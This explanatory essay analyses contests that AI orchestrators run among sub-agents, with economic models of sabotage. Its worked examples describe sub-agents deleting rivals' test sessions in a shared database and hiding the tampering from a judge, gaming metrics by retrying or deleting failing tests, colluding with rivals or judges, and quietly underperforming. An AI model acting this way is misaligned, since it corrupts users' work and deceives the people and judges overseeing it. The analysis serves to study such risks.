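# Sabotage, metric gaming and collusion in tournaments that AI orchestrators run among their sub-agents

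## How AI orchestrators run contests among sub-agents

An AI orchestrator is an AI system that assigns work to other AI agents and decides what to do with their results. The agents it starts and directs are its sub-agents, which are often copies of the same model. Often an orchestrator divides the labour, so that one sub-agent writes the database code and another the login page. *Introducing Projects* (Lindh, September 2026) describes a coordinator of this kind, which the code-editor company Cursor built to delegate tasks to thousands of sub-agents. But an orchestrator can also run an internal tournament, in which it gives the same task to several sub-agents, compares what they return and keeps the best. Firms do something similar when they promote whichever employee performs best, and since the 1980s economists have studied how such schemes can lead people to harm their rivals, game the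 measure or agree to slack off. How far their results apply to AI sub-agents depends a good deal on who runs the contest, who judges it, and what the contestants can reach during it.

### One coding task, several attempts

One example task, from the *Worktrees* page of the Cursor editor's documentation, is to fix a flaky logout test. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others although nobody has changed the code. Suppose this one fails because it sometimes checks whether the user has logged out before the server has finished ending the session. A good repair makes the test wait for the server's confirmation, while a poor one just reruns the test whenever it fails.

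The orchestrator begins by briefing each sub-agent on what is wrong, where the relevant code is and what would count as done. In Coder's tool Mux, the parent agent does a little analysis first so that its sub-agents don't all have to repeat it, but it still leaves them room to approach the problem independently, according to Coder's *Best of N*. A fuller brief saves tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes, and that users pay for), but it probably also makes the attempts more alike, which defeats some of the purpose of having several.

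Each sub-agent then works in its own copy of the project. Cursor makes these copies with worktrees, a feature of the version-control program Git that gives one repository several separate folders of working files. The sub-agents read and edit the code, run the tests and stop. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, then scores or ranks the attempts. The orchestrator or the user brings the winning change into the main copy, and the other attempts usually go unused.

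### Best-of-N with an automatic judge

Best-of-N means running N attempts at one task and keeping the one that scores highest. More attempts raise the chance that at least one is good. If each attempt independently has probability p of producing a good repair, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p = 0.3, it rises from 30% for one attempt to 83% for five.

The user only gets that 83% if the judge recognises the good repair. A judge that picks at random brings the figure back to 30%, and one that finds a good repair in four out of five cases where there is one gives about 67%. The whole gain from best-of-N therefore depends on the judge, which is one reason it matters so much if a contestant can influence the judge. The gain also depends on the attempts being independent, and copies of one model given the same brief tend to do the same thing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent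 systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents built a game together, without competing, and 18 of 30 chose the same name for their branch of the code. If five attempts at the logout test always succeeded or failed together, running all five would still produce a good repair only 30% of the time.

Cursor has changed its version of best-of-N several times. Version 2.0 of the editor, announced in Cursor's *New Coding Model and Agent Interface*, let a user run up to eight agents on a single prompt, each in an isolated copy of the codebase, but left the comparison to the user. Version 2.2, in December 2025, added an automatic judge. According to the release notes, *Debug Mode, Plan Mode Improvements, Multi-Agent Judging, and Pinned Chats*, the judge waits until all the parallel agents have finished, evaluates every run, recommends one and attaches a comment explaining the choice. A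 reply on Cursor's forum, apparently from a member of staff, added that the judge examines the logic of each solution and explores the codebase to check that it is correct, but does not specifically optimise for code size, style, architecture or cost. The judge could therefore rate two correct repairs of the logout test about equally, even if one took five lines and the other five hundred.

In April 2026 Cursor 3 deprecated the older selection in the editor in favor of a typed command, /best-of-n. The command runs one task across several models at once, each in its own worktree. A parent agent comments on the results, and the user picks one or, according to Cursor's announcement of the redesign, asks the parent to merge parts of different attempts. The command never applies a winner by itself. Several users complained that the new arrangement was unreliable. One reported that when an agent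 failed to create its worktree, it sometimes carried on in the main project folder, where contestants are not supposed to work.

Cursor was renamed Grok Build on 30 November 2026. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that it keeps the agent harness, the software that connects the models to files and tools. Cornelißen (2026) wrote in *Cursor wird Grok Build* that the editor, its agent sessions and other suppliers' models should keep working as before. That promise is broad enough to cover the /best-of-n command but does not name it.

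Bernstein, a smaller tool for running coding agents, uses best-of-N only when the operator asks for it. It allows at most five candidates, all running the same model unless the operator changes the settings. According to Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation*, the default judge is a model from the cheap tier. This keeps costs down, since the attempts already multiply the disk space and the agent budget, but it can leave a weak model grading the work of stronger ones.

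### Repeated pairwise ranking in Co-Scientist

Best-of-N compares a handful of attempts once, whereas Co-Scientist, a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses, ranks its candidates repeatedly and uses the ranking to decide what to work on next. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues presented it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Nature, May 2026). A scientist states a research goal in ordinary language. A supervisor agent then breaks the goal into steps and coordinates a group of specialised agents, all of which run on Google's Gemini model.

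The generation agent searches the literature and writes the initial hypotheses, which a reflection agent reviews for correctness, quality and novelty. The ranking agent then compares hypotheses in pairs, using direct comparisons and simulated scientific debates. The evolution agent refines or combines the highest-ranked hypotheses, and the new versions go through review and ranking again. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026) also lists a meta-review agent, which draws lessons from the debates to improve the rest of the system and writes the final proposal. A proximity agent removes duplicates and organises the matches, according to Google Cloud's *Accelerate research and development with Co-Scientist agent*. An agent that arranges matches can affect the ranking without judging any of them.

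The ranking uses Elo ratings, a method that the physicist Arpad Elo designed for chess. Every contestant has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives a prediction of who will win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and the constant K sets how fast ratings move. If K is 32, a common value in chess, and hypotheses A and B have ratings of 1,200 and 1,400, A's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or about 0.24. If A wins anyway, it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and moves to 1,224, while B drops to 1,376. If B wins, as expected, A loses only about 8 points and drops to 1,192, while B rises to 1,408.

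Elo scoring is purely relative. One side gains whatever the other loses, so a contestant's reward depends on how it compares with the others. Absolute scoring would measure each hypothesis against a fixed standard, such as a laboratory test result, and all of them could pass or all could fail. Under Elo, a hypothesis can rise because it improved or because its opponent looked worse, and the rating does not show which. The rating also records only what this judge preferred.

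The contestants in Co-Scientist's tournament are hypotheses, which are pieces of text and can't try harder or interfere with each other. Only the agents that write, revise, pair or judge the hypotheses could behave strategically, and in the published descriptions, none of these agents has a stake in a particular entry.

### Contests that agents set up themselves

Agents that disagree can sometimes propose a contest to settle it themselves, without an outside organiser. Copies of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 did this in several runs of an experiment in which Anthropic had given them incompatible instructions. Two sub-agents with different fixes for the logout test might agree to run the test a thousand times with each fix and keep the one that produces fewer failures.

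This resembles best-of-N, except that the contestants do the organiser's job. They choose the measure, decide who applies it, and settle what the loser must give up. Each agent already has a repair when it negotiates the measure, and may well know which measure would favour it. The result stands only until the loser rejects it or somebody with authority over both agents steps in.

### Who does what, and who can reach what

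In these contests, an organiser sets the task and the rules, contestants produce the entries, and a judge compares them. People, models and ordinary programs can fill any of these three roles, and one agent can hold two at once.

| | Best-of-N in a coding tool | Co-Scientist | Contest that agents propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | User or parent agent | Supervisor agent, working to a scientist's goal | The contestants |
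| Contestants | Separate runs of one or more models | Hypotheses that agents write and revise | The agents and their programs |
| Judge | Judge model, parent agent or user | Ranking agent | A measurement that the contestants agree on |
| What contestants share | The original code, and whatever the setup leaves in common | A pool of hypotheses and feedback | Often files, a server and messages |
| What follows from winning | The change goes into the project | Further refinement, perhaps a place in the final proposal | The losers give way |

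The instruction to repair a logout test need not mention rivals, so a contestant in best-of-N may have no information about them. Worktrees separate the contestants' working files, but the runs can still share other resources. One sample setup in the documentation copies a settings file from the main project into each worktree and then runs the project's database migrations, which are scripts that alter a database's structure. If those settings point to a single development database, as they easily might, every contestant is working on the same data. Cursor's page also advises against linking a worktree to the main project's installed packages, because doing so can cause problems in the main copy.

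The judge might see only the finished change, or also the contestant's full record of what it did and why. Lin (2026), in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, compared an old and a new system in which many Cursor agents divided up the work of building a database program, which was not a tournament. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reported that Cursor had given one reviewer a worker's whole transcript, another only the output and a third only the codebase. No single view caught everything. For instance, a judge that saw only the final code for the logout test would miss that a contestant had tampered with the shared database and then tidied up.

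### Sabotage, metric gaming and collusion

Economists describe a contest by its prize and the effort that goes into winning it. The prize is whatever follows from winning, which for a sub-agent could be selection, permission to keep running, more computing power or, if the contest is part of training, a reward that changes the model. The prize spread is the difference between what the winner gets and what a loser gets. The spread shrinks when a parent agent merges good parts of several attempts, because a losing attempt can still contribute something. Effort is work that improves a contestant's own result but uses up tokens, time or budget.

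Sabotage is using resources to lower a rival's result or score in order to win. In the logout task, a contestant might discover that all the runs use one test database and write a script that deletes its rivals' login sessions during their final tests. The script uses up tokens without improving the contestant's own repair.

Metric gaming raises a contestant's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. Suppose contestants are asked to fix a timing fault that makes a test fail intermittently, and the judge counts passing runs. A contestant can raise its score without fixing the fault by making the test retry until it passes, or by removing the check that sometimes fails.

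In explicit collusion, contestants use messages to agree with each other, or with a judge, to act against the organiser's purpose. Two contestants that share a message board might agree to both submit the quick retry and not look for the timing fault, so that the judge has nothing better to choose. A judge could also agree with one contestant to favour any change that contains a particular comment.

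Tacit collusion produces the same outcome without an agreement. Contestants might read one another's progress logs, notice that everyone has stopped at the retry, and stop there as well. Copies of one model might also do this without watching each other, if each works out that the others will settle for the retry and that further effort is not worth the tokens. This second route is hard to distinguish from an innocent shared mistake, in which every copy submits the retry because none of them thought of anything else. An experimenter could test for the difference by telling one copy that its rivals are working hard on a real repair, which gives it a reason to do more only if it was holding back.

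Sabotage damages a rival's work or misleads the judge about it. Honest criticism also lowers a rival's score, but it helps the organiser. A contestant that tells the judge "this change only hides the fault" may make its rival lose, but if the remark is true, the judge is better informed. The definition does not clearly settle whether a contestant commits sabotage if it says only true things but reports every flaw in its rivals' work and none in its own.

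Agents can do as much damage to one another's work by accident as on purpose. In the older of the two Cursor systems, one run accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts (cases where agents' edits clash and the software cannot combine them automatically), and The Decoder reported that 1,173 agents were involved in conflicts over a single file. Those agents were dividing a job rather than competing. Five contestants that share a test database could likewise log out one another's test users without meaning to. The outcome alone seldom shows whether damage was deliberate. A contestant's written reasoning may help, and so may a comparison with runs that offer no prize. If the damage is just as frequent in those runs, the wish to win is a poor explanation for it.

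The remaining kind of cheating is metric gaming that doesn't interfere with a rival. Cheating counts as sabotage if it affects a rival's repair or the judge's view of that repair. A contestant that deletes its own failing check does neither, though it may take first place from an honest contestant. The honest contestant's lower rank doesn't by itself show sabotage, because in a contest by rank, good work also pushes others down. The same is true of a lower Elo rating, since the loser's rating falls after every match, even a fair one.

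## Why a sub-agent would act as though it wanted to win

People compete for a promotion because it brings more pay. A sub-agent isn't paid, and after it submits its repair of the logout test it may never run again, whichever repair the orchestrator picks. A prize may therefore not matter to it. If so, an orchestrator could rank its sub-agents without giving any of them a reason to cheat, and most of what economists know about contests would not apply.

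Two experiments on single models, neither in an orchestrated tournament, support this objection. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on eight tasks that economists use to measure how hard people work, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model tried each task 20 times. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on accuracy. On four tasks the models already scored 90% or more without the promise, so they had little room to improve, but on three others they scored below 40% and the promise made no detectable difference there either.

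Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested something closer to a tournament. They first inferred which outcomes each of seven models preferred from its repeated choices between pairs, such as saving lives in one country or another. Then they asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations as entries in a competition. If an entry was the best, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had sometimes ranked high and sometimes low. Judge models that could not see which outcome was at stake compared the entries. Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance.

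These results make it doubtful that an orchestrator can get more effort from a sub-agent by describing an attractive prize. But neither experiment offered the prizes a sub-agent might actually get, such as selection or more computing power, and neither gave a model any way to harm a rival. A model can also act as though it wanted to win without valuing a prize. Its prompt may include an instruction to compete, its training may have rewarded it for outperforming others, a selection process may keep the prompts or habits of winners, or it may have a goal that it can meet only if its version is chosen.

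### Instructions to compete

Zhou and Ackerman also tested the first of these routes by adding a passage that stressed the importance of the competition and the need to perform well. Entries written with this passage won 76.8% of comparisons, and the improvement was reliable in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. When the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled", the win rate was 61.2%. The models could evidently do better work and the judges could recognise it, so a fault in the test does not explain why the preferred prizes failed. If an orchestrator tells its sub-agents to beat the others, they may compete simply because they follow instructions, much as competitive prompts made the debating agents in *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) more aggressive.

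A prompt can also show a scoreboard without telling the model to win. *neuralFOMO* (Pungalia, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested how eight models respond to a scoreboard in a simulated game. The model chooses among four options that change its own score and a peer's. In one version, option A gives the model 5 points and the peer 7, and option B gives them 4 and 1. Option C gives the model 2 points and takes 2 from the peer, while D takes 1 from the model and 6 from the peer. A model that is maximizing only its own total should pick A. Picking B earns it one point less but turns a two-point deficit into a three-point lead.

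Each conversation had three turns. The model first made a choice, then learned that it was ahead or behind by a small or large margin, and finally saw what the peer had supposedly chosen. It could revise its choice after each update. The researchers invented the peer's moves, so no second model played. They ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs.

Llama 4 Maverick went furthest. In the version above, it started with B, switched to C when it was behind and ended with D, giving up a point to make the peer lose six. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash changed their choices with the circumstances, and GPT-5-mini sometimes gave up points to close a gap. In one conversation, a Qwen model dropped from 5 points to 1 after the peer made an aggressive move. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 kept choosing B in two of the three versions. Pungalia and colleagues describe Grok-3-mini as consistently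 putting its own points first.

The study's labels for the models are less reliable than the choices it recorded. Mistral Small 3.2 also kept choosing B, yet Pungalia and colleagues call it cooperative in their detailed results and call Claude a rigid competitor. Their abstract describes Mistral as maximising its own gains, which would have meant choosing A. Mistral defended B as the fairest option, but in the version above, B leaves a larger gap between the players than A does and gives both of them fewer points. The prompt also presented the game as a 100-point evaluation, which a model could reasonably read as a hint that rank mattered. Still, the game shows that several models from 2025 would give up a few points to stay ahead when the prompt displayed a rival's score, even with no wage and no real rival.

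Models do not always behave worse when they are behind. In a simulated tournament in *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents chose content to post on forums and knew one another's scores. They picked the most harmful category 37.2% of the time when above the median score and 37.8% when below it. But nine of the ten would have scored higher without their harmful choices, so the result may not apply to a contest in which harming others raises an agent's score.

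### Training on relative success

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, does this by comparing several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and usually divides by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are:

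advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, as *DR²Seg* (2026) points out, so the training signal is relative even if the scores are absolute.

Suppose five attempts at the logout repair, A to E, each get ten test runs and score one point for every run that passes. The table shows their advantages in a fair contest and after B has interfered with A's test data.

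| Attempt | Score, fair contest | Advantage | Score after B interferes | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | +1.83 | 3 | −0.82 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1.22 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1.22 |
| D | 3 | −0.91 | 3 | −0.82 |
| E | 3 | −0.91 | 3 | −0.82 |

B's repair is no better than before, but training now strengthens what B did, including the interference. It also makes good repairs like A's less likely, and C benefits without having done anything.

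This can happen only if B can reach something that A depends on. In ordinary GRPO the attempts run separately and the algorithm compares them afterwards. The reason that this removes the opening for sabotage is easiest to see if the comparison is rewritten for a group of K attempts:

score − group average = ((K − 1) / K) × (own score − average of the rivals' scores)

An isolated attempt cannot affect its rivals' scores, so it can raise its advantage only by raising its own score. The model need not know that other attempts exist. In a shared environment, an attempt can also lower its rivals' scores. With five attempts, gaining one point adds 0.8 to the difference between its score and the group average, and taking one point from a rival adds 0.2. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that occurs, so training on isolated attempts cannot teach a model to damage its rivals' work.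 It can still teach the model to game the metric, since deleting a failing check raises the attempt's score.

Some newer methods make the scores relative as well. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge model scoring attempts one at a time tended to give scores in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, where random variation in its judgments could hide real differences. *ArenaRL* instead has the judge compare attempts in pairs, reading the reasoning and tool use as well as the answer, and ranks them through a knockout tournament. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) uses a similar scheme for long written answers, in which the winners advance through several rounds and the points they collect become training reward. Because both methods rank finished attempts, a contestant can win only by producing an attempt the judge prefers, unless the attempts share tools or files that one of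 them can alter.

Whether sub-agents learn to compete with each other also depends on what training compares. In the form of GRPO that *Dr. MAS* (2026) describes for training a team of agents, whole runs by the team are compared, and every agent in a run gets the same advantage. Two sub-agents in the same run therefore gain from each other's good work and compete only with other runs of the team.

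Outsiders know little about which arrangement the leading companies use. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) reviewed the public record up to May 2026. The clearest case it found of a trained orchestrator was Kimi's Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot, which can direct hundreds of sub-agents. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had published descriptions of coding tools with parallel agents but had not disclosed whether they trained the agents to coordinate, so outsiders cannot tell whether a sub-agent in those tools has ever trained against rivals in a shared workspace.

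In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, imagined such training for several agents working on one task, with each agent's reward depending on how much it seemed to have contributed. He argued that this would encourage them to free-ride, claim credit deceptively and obscure their work so that others could not take credit for it. In automated research, for instance, agents that can see one another's code changes might learn to make their own changes hard to follow. Anderson reports no experiment that tests this prediction, but he does cite one piece of evidence that training can produce ruthless competition. Claude's illegal cartels in the business simulation Vending-Bench Arena disappeared after Anthropic removed certain training.

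### Selection of winning prompts

Selection can favour winning behaviour even if no agent is trained or told to compete. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) showed this with populations of 20 agents that answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. A typical question asked for the difference between two products of five-digit numbers.

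Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer and let them write tokens for free. The other had no fines but charged 1 unit for every token an agent wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and was replaced. The new agent's prompt was a reworded copy of one used by the five most profitable survivors, and the model that reworded it had no information about the market. The agents never learned the payment rule or how they were doing, and they had no memory of earlier rounds.

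Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over the 25 rounds in the market that fined wrong answers. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market that charged for tokens, although that market neither rewarded nor punished accuracy. First-round answers there averaged 309 tokens, and an agent that keeps using that many loses 209 units a round and goes bankrupt in the fifth. The survivors' prompts increasingly told the model to answer without showing any working (one began "You are a silent calculator"), and average use fell to 160 tokens. But the model needed the working to get the sums right, so selection for short answers also favored wrong ones.

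Rewording the prompts might have changed behaviour by itself, so the researchers ran a third version with no payments that replaced two randomly chosen agents each round. Accuracy in that version rose from 38% to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant. The collapse in the token market was therefore in the opposite direction to any drift the rewording caused. Each version ran ten times, and in eight of the ten token market runs, every surviving agent descended from a single founder.

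Pilgrim and colleagues used one model and one kind of task, and they chose a task in which accuracy was known to depend on written working. The agents also could not affect one another, so sabotage was impossible. If they had shared a workspace, the same process could presumably have spread a prompt that led the agents using it to obstruct others, provided that this kept them solvent. The result matters for an internal tournament when something carries over from one contest to the next. An orchestrator that saves the winner's prompt, notes or working methods for later sub-agents is selecting among them, even if it doesn't intend to, whereas one that keeps only the repaired code and starts every contest from the same brief is not.

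### Goals that only a winner can meet

A sub-agent may also need to win to finish its job, depending on small differences in how the job is worded. If it is told to write a repair for the logout test, it succeeds once it has written a good one. If it is told to make sure the test gets fixed, a rival's repair will do just as well, and helping the rival may be the quickest way to succeed. But if it is told to get its own repair into the main copy of the code, every other contestant is an obstacle.

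Zhou and Ackerman's negative result is only weak evidence against this route, because their prizes were separate from the task. A model could write an excellent essay without caring what the sponsor funded afterwards. On this route, winning is part of the task, and developers train models heavily to complete tasks. This route seems to need the fewest assumptions of the four. There is also some evidence for it outside tournaments, where Anthropic's agents with conflicting goals for a shared codebase tried to shut one another down.

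An orchestrator could create such a goal by accident. It might tell each of five sub-agents to see its change through until it is merged. That instruction is sensible for an agent working alone, but in a tournament only one of the five can carry it out.

### How sub-agents differ from employees

Even where winning shapes what a sub-agent does, its incentives to limit effort differ from an employee's. Effort takes an employee's time and energy, while a sub-agent's effort uses tokens that somebody else pays for. Belotti and colleagues calculated this cost by multiplying the tokens that a model read and wrote by their prices. The two most accurate models cost less than 25 cents per task on average, for all 20 attempts together. The sub-agent doesn't pay this bill, so it has a reason to hold back only if it has a fixed budget, has instructions to be economical, or comes from training or selection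 that favoured short answers. With a fixed budget, tokens spent on interfering with a rival can't be spent on the repair.

Employees can quit or never apply, so a firm with a brutal promotion contest has to pay people enough to put up with it, which gives it a reason to moderate the rules. An orchestrator simply starts its sub-agents, which cannot decline to take part the way a job applicant can, though they can refuse a task or do it badly. When winning would have funded a harmful cause, Zhou and Ackerman found that some models refused, and the entries the others wrote won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated prize. A sub-agent may therefore stay in a contest and quietly underperform.

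An orchestrator can also copy its sub-agents. It can run the same model on the same task with and without a rival and see what the contest changes, whereas an employer can never observe one employee in both situations from the same starting point. Copies of one model have the same underlying ability, so when they get the same brief, chance may explain most of the difference between first and last place. An orchestrator can also give the winner's prompt to every sub-agent it starts afterwards, while a firm can promote a successful employee only once.

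Finally, copies tend to choose alike. Zhang and colleagues observed that one model's attempts grow more similar as training goes on. Anderson argues that misbehaviour is likely to be correlated too, so if one copy misbehaves in a particular situation, others in that situation probably will too. Suppose that each of five contestants would sabotage its rivals in one contest out of ten. About 41% of contests will contain at least one saboteur if the contestants decide independently, but only 10% will if they always decide alike. In that 10%, all five will be saboteurs, so an organiser who looks for a contestant that behaves differently from the rest will find none.

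## When scoring by rank makes sabotage pay

A contestant that acts as though it wanted to win can improve its own work or damage a rival's. Economists have worked out when each strategy benefits employees competing for a promotion. Their results are mostly mathematical derivations, with some experiments on people, and none comes from a tournament among AI agents. But the math applies to anything that behaves as though it were weighing a prize against the drawbacks of pursuing it.

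### Effort, luck and one prize

*Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) analyses a contest between two workers. Each worker's result is effort plus luck, meaning everything the worker can't control. The better result earns the larger of two prizes. The organiser fixes both prizes in advance, so a narrow win pays as much as an easy one. Luck also affects the results of two sub-agents with the same brief, because a model generates text partly at random and one copy may happen to open the right file first.

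Contestant A beats contestant B if A's lead in effort is greater than B's lead in luck:

effort of A − effort of B > luck of B − luck of A

Call the right-hand side the luck difference. Let G(x) be the probability that it is less than x, and let g(x) be its density, which is the rate at which that probability grows as x grows. A's chance of winning is then G(effort of A − effort of B), and its expected payoff is

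loser's prize + prize spread × chance of winning − cost of effort

One more unit of effort raises A's chance of winning by g(effort of A − effort of B). Multiplying this by the prize spread gives the value of that unit to A. A should keep adding effort until the next unit would cost more than that. B faces the same calculation, and if the two have the same costs they choose the same effort, so the gap between them is zero and the condition becomes

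marginal cost of effort = prize spread × g(0)

The marginal cost is the cost of the last unit of effort. The term g(0) measures how often luck leaves the two contestants so close that a little extra effort decides the contest. A larger gap between the prizes therefore brings more effort, while raising both prizes by the same amount affects only whether anyone wants to enter. More luck usually means less effort, since close finishes become rarer. Because both contestants work equally hard, each still wins half the time.

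### Why organisers use rank

Lazear and Rosen showed that paying for each unit of output, or paying a bonus for beating a fixed standard, can produce the same effort as rewarding rank when workers care only about their average payoff. The case for rewarding rank therefore depends on measurement and risk.

Judging which of two results is better is often easier than judging how good either is. Salespeople, whose sales are easy to count, typically earn piece rates, whereas executives compete for promotion. *ArenaRL* found that judge models have a similar difficulty when they score attempts one at a time.

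Ranking also cancels any luck that all the contestants share. If the test server is slow one afternoon and every repair of the logout test passes two fewer runs than it should, the order stays the same, but a fixed pass mark might reject a good repair. However, a contestant's rank also depends on its rival's private luck. If each contestant's own luck has variance v, comparing two contestants gives a variance of 2v, while scoring one against a fixed standard gives v plus the variance of the shared luck. Ranking is therefore less noisy only if the shared luck varies more than the private luck. Green and Stokey's *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts* (1983) reaches a similar conclusion for workers who dislike risk. The best tournament beats the best individual contracts if the shared luck varies enough, and loses to them if there is none.

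Ranking attempts at the same coding task makes sense because they share a brief, a codebase, a judge and often a server. But a shared server also lets contestants reach one another.

### The sabotage condition

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argued that when rewards depend on relative comparisons, a more compressed pay scale reduces uncooperative behaviour that harms the firm. To see why such behaviour pays at all, suppose each contestant can also spend resources on taking points off its rival:

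result of A = effort of A − sabotage by B + luck of A

B's result has the same form. A now wins if

(effort of A + sabotage by A) − (effort of B + sabotage by B) > luck difference

A's effort and A's sabotage enter this sum in the same way, so a point taken from B is worth exactly as much to A as a point added to its own result. The condition for sabotage therefore has the same right-hand side as the condition for effort:

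marginal cost of sabotage = prize spread × g(0)

If contestants were scored against a fixed standard that any number of them could meet, A would gain nothing by taking a point from B, so even sabotage that took very little effort would be a waste.

*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) gives a more general version for any number of contestants. A contestant attacks a particular rival until the increase in its own chance of winning, multiplied by the prize spread, equals the marginal cost of the attack. That cost includes the effort of carrying out and hiding the attack, and the expected punishment. For a sub-agent it would also include tokens, and a trained reluctance to touch other agents' files would have the same effect as raising it. If the marginal cost exceeds the gain even for the first step, the contestant does best not to sabotage at all.

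### A worked example

Suppose the luck difference is equally likely to fall anywhere from −5 to 5. Real luck would probably bunch nearer the middle, but a flat distribution keeps the arithmetic simple. The range is ten units wide, so the density is 0.1. The winner gets 10 and the loser gets 0, so a one-point lead is worth 10 × 0.1 = 1.

Effort e costs e²/2 and sabotage s costs s², so their marginal costs are e and 2s. Setting each marginal cost equal to 1 gives an effort of 1 and sabotage of 0.5. Each contestant's effort adds 1 point to its result and its rival's sabotage removes 0.5, which leaves 0.5. Each wins half the time, so its expected prize is 5. Subtracting 0.5 for effort and 0.25 for sabotage gives an expected payoff of 4.25.

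If sabotage were impossible, each contestant would still choose an effort of 1, but would get a result of 1 and a payoff of 4.5. Sabotage destroys half the work and makes both contestants worse off without changing either one's chance of winning, yet neither gains by giving it up alone. The table shows one contestant's expected payoff when both keep their effort at 1 and each chooses a sabotage level of either 0 or 0.5.

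| | Rival does not sabotage | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Contestant does not sabotage | 4.50 | 4.00 |
| Contestant sabotages | 4.75 | 4.25 |

Whatever the rival does, sabotage pays 0.25 more.

Suppose the organiser halves the spread by paying 7.5 and 2.5. A one-point lead is then worth only 0.5, so effort falls to 0.5 and sabotage to 0.25. Each contestant's payoff rises to about 4.81, because they work and sabotage less while the prizes still average 5. But the organiser's net result drops from 0.5 to 0.25, because effort and sabotage have both halved. With these costs, a narrower spread can't reduce sabotage without reducing effort in the same proportion.

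Making the first step of sabotage costly has a different effect. In the example, a tiny amount of sabotage costs almost nothing, so some sabotage is always worthwhile. If each point of sabotage cost an extra 1, the marginal cost would start at 1, which is as much as a point is worth, so sabotage would stop and effort would stay at 1.

The example also shows why a contest needs luck. If the luck difference ran only from −1 to 1, a one-point lead would be worth 5, and the formulas would give an effort of 5 and sabotage of 2.5. Together these would cost 18.75, while the expected prize is only 5, so a contestant would do better to give up. But then its rival could relax, which would give the first contestant a reason to compete again. Lazear and Rosen noted that with too little luck, no pair of fixed choices is stable. Copies of one model may come close to this, since they tend to do similar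 work and share much of their luck. As their results become more alike, a single point is worth more, and each copy has a stronger reason to sabotage a rival.

Suppose a sub-agent has 50,000 tokens left in a fixed budget and can't save them, whereas an employee can choose to save effort. The sub-agent has the best chance of winning if it spends each token, on its own work or on sabotage, wherever it most improves its score relative to its rival's. The prize spread multiplies the value of both uses equally, so halving the spread wouldn't change the choice. This is unusual in models of employees. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention that Chen, an economist, found a case in which sabotage doesn't depend on the spread, but only under very restrictive assumptions. It may be normal for a sub-agent with tokens to spare. Sabotage would be most tempting late in the contest, when the agent's own repair already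 passes nearly every run and more work on it would add little.

### Why more contestants usually means less sabotage

*Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon, meaning one that occurs mainly when there are few contestants, because it has a positive externality. The saboteur bears the whole cost but shares the gain with every other contestant except the victim.

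Each of N equal contestants has a 1/N chance of winning. If one of them eliminates a rival, the remaining N − 1 contestants share the victim's chance equally, so the saboteur's chance rises to 1/(N − 1).

| Contestants | Chance before | Chance after removing one rival | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 0.011 |

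In a tournament with ten contestants, one that sabotages a single rival gains about 1/45 of what it would gain with only two contestants, and the eight contestants not involved each gain as much as the saboteur.

Smaller attacks follow the same pattern. Adding a point to one's own result changes the ranking exactly as taking a point from every rival would. For three contestants, Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, proved that the gain from extra effort equals the sum of the gains from sabotaging each of the two rivals. With N equal contestants, taking a point from one rival is therefore worth only 1/(N − 1) as much as adding a point to one's own result. The same ratio holds for the group comparison in GRPO. If the organiser of the worked example adds contestants and adjusts the prize so that a point of effort is still worth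 1, each contestant's total sabotage falls from 0.5 with one rival to 0.125 with four and about 0.06 with nine.

This protection disappears if one act harms all the rivals at once, because such an act is worth as much as an equal improvement in one's own result, however many rivals there are. Each contestant in the example would go back to 0.5. If the damage adds up, each of five contestants would lose 0.5 to each of its four rivals, a total of 2 points, which is twice what its own effort contributes.

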